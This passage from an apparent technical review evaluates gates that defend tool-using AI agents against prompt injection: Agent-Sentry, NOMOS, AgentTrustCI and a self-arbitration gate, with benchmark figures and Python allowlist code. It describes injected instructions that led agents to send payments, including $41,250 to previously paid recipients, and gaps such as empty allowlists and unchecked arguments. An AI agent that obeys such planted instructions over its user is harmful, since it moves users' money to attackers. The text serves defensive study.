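Agent-Sentry's cost depends on whether its rules have already seen the test. Sequeira and colleagues used 670 recorded runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, of which 126 were benign. In this comparison, utility for the two Agent-Sentry versions means the share of benign runs that the system let through:

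| System | Utility | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry with patterns, tested on the runs it learned from | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Agent-Sentry with patterns, tested on other runs | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Agent-Sentry with a trained classifier, tested on other runs | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Progent | 93.7% | 88.4% |

The paper's summary gives the figures in the top row. Sequeira and colleagues consider the version in that row the fair comparison with Progent, whose rules also draw on knowledge of the whole benchmark. The lower rows are more relevant to a company deciding whether to install the system, because its users will make requests that no earlier run contains. The trained classifier did much better on the larger set of 5,380 runs, where it had far more examples to learn from. It reached 96.4% utility and blocked 96.8% of attacks.

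Developers can find many bad rules before users do by replaying old runs through the gate. Yu and colleagues did this with a telephone company's policy, which required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule had passed every check of its structure, but it reversed the policy and forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. It would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had ended successfully.

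### Attackers and test authors

None of the three papers had independent attackers try to defeat its gate. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* lists 473 further attacks, but 440 never reached the gate, and none adapted to earlier refusals. The remaining 33 revealed a mistake. The software rejected records that were too old but accepted one dated ten minutes in the future, because its age was negative.

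Sequeira and colleagues varied the wording of the injections and found that Agent-Sentry blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of attacks with each of three wordings, which is evidence that the system doesn't depend on particular phrases. The experiment didn't test attackers who know how the system works, and the researchers acknowledge that a realistic fake invoice with the attacker's account number might get through. The system also relies partly on the agent's own model to report where each value came from.

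Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS with harder injections, which claimed that the account holder had approved the payment and that the recipient was already known. These succeeded in 34.7% of 144 runs without a defence and in none with the gate. In seven of the gated runs, however, the agent sent an injected payment to someone the user had paid before. The rule allows this because it checks who receives the money, not whether the user asked for the payment. When the agent ran on a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and faced the ordinary injections, it sent injected payments to previously paid recipients in 11 of 140 runs. These payments totalled $41,250, most of it in four instalments of $10,000.

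The people who built the defences also wrote much of the material that tested them. Leong designed both the attacks and the gate in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, and nobody has independently replicated the results. Agent-Sentry's larger test set reuses attacks from the two public benchmarks, but a language model generated its user tasks. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for each suite, knowing what the attacks were, and revised the banking policy after seeing it block honest tasks. In response to this concern, they cite τ²-bench, where the policies came with the benchmark and the rules still prevented most violations. Those tasks contain no attacker, so the results show that the compiler can handle someone else's policy, but not that the resulting rules stop prompt injection.

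### Empty lists and missing rules

A gate also needs an answer for calls that no rule covers. Gupta (2026), in *AgentTrustCI*, describes a framework that tests recorded agent runs before developers release a new version. Each test case can list the tools that the agent may use, but an empty list restricts nothing. In Python, the difference between this behaviour and a stricter one is a few words:

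```python
def lenient(tool, allowed):
    return not allowed or tool in allowed

def strict(tool, allowed):
    return tool in allowed
```

| Allowlist | `lenient` permits | `strict` permits |
|---|---|---|
| `["fetch_paper"]` | `fetch_paper` | `fetch_paper` |
| `[]` | Every tool | No tool |
| `None`, because the settings failed to load | Every tool | No tool, if the gate treats the error as a refusal |

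The lenient version is convenient in a test framework because a test case about a wrong answer doesn't have to list any tools. It would be dangerous in a gate that protects a running agent. If someone deleted the last entry or the settings file failed to load, the agent would gain access to everything, and its users would notice no change. With the strict version, the agent would stop working until somebody repaired the list.

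Gupta's framework has similar defaults for arguments. It doesn't check the arguments of a tool that has no parameter rule, and it compares a value with a list of permitted values only if the value is present. Gupta wrote all 55 of the framework's test cases, and in one of them the intended result is to accept an extra argument that no rule covers. The framework classified all 55 correctly, so it accepted the extra argument. In a live tool, such an argument could be as harmful as the `proxies` field in Strands Agents.

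The NOMOS gate also permits calls that no rule covers. In the τ²-bench shop tasks, 40 calls still broke the policy with the gate in place. Of these, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules, and another nine used a tool for changing a customer's address, which was missing from the rule that required confirmation. Agent-Sentry's pattern-based version also allows calls that match none of its patterns.

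The gate for `fetch_paper` at the start of this section refuses tools that have no entry, but it has a gap of its own. If a developer wrote `"fetch_paper": {}`, the loop would have nothing to test and the gate would accept every address. Two more lines before the loop close the gap:

```python
    if set(arguments) - set(RULES[tool]):
        return refuse("an argument has no rule")
```

The developer then has to give every argument an entry, even if the entry permits any value that fits the schema. The loop also currently refuses a call that omits an optional argument with a rule, such as `max_pages`. The gate should require only the arguments that the schema requires, and test the others when they are present.
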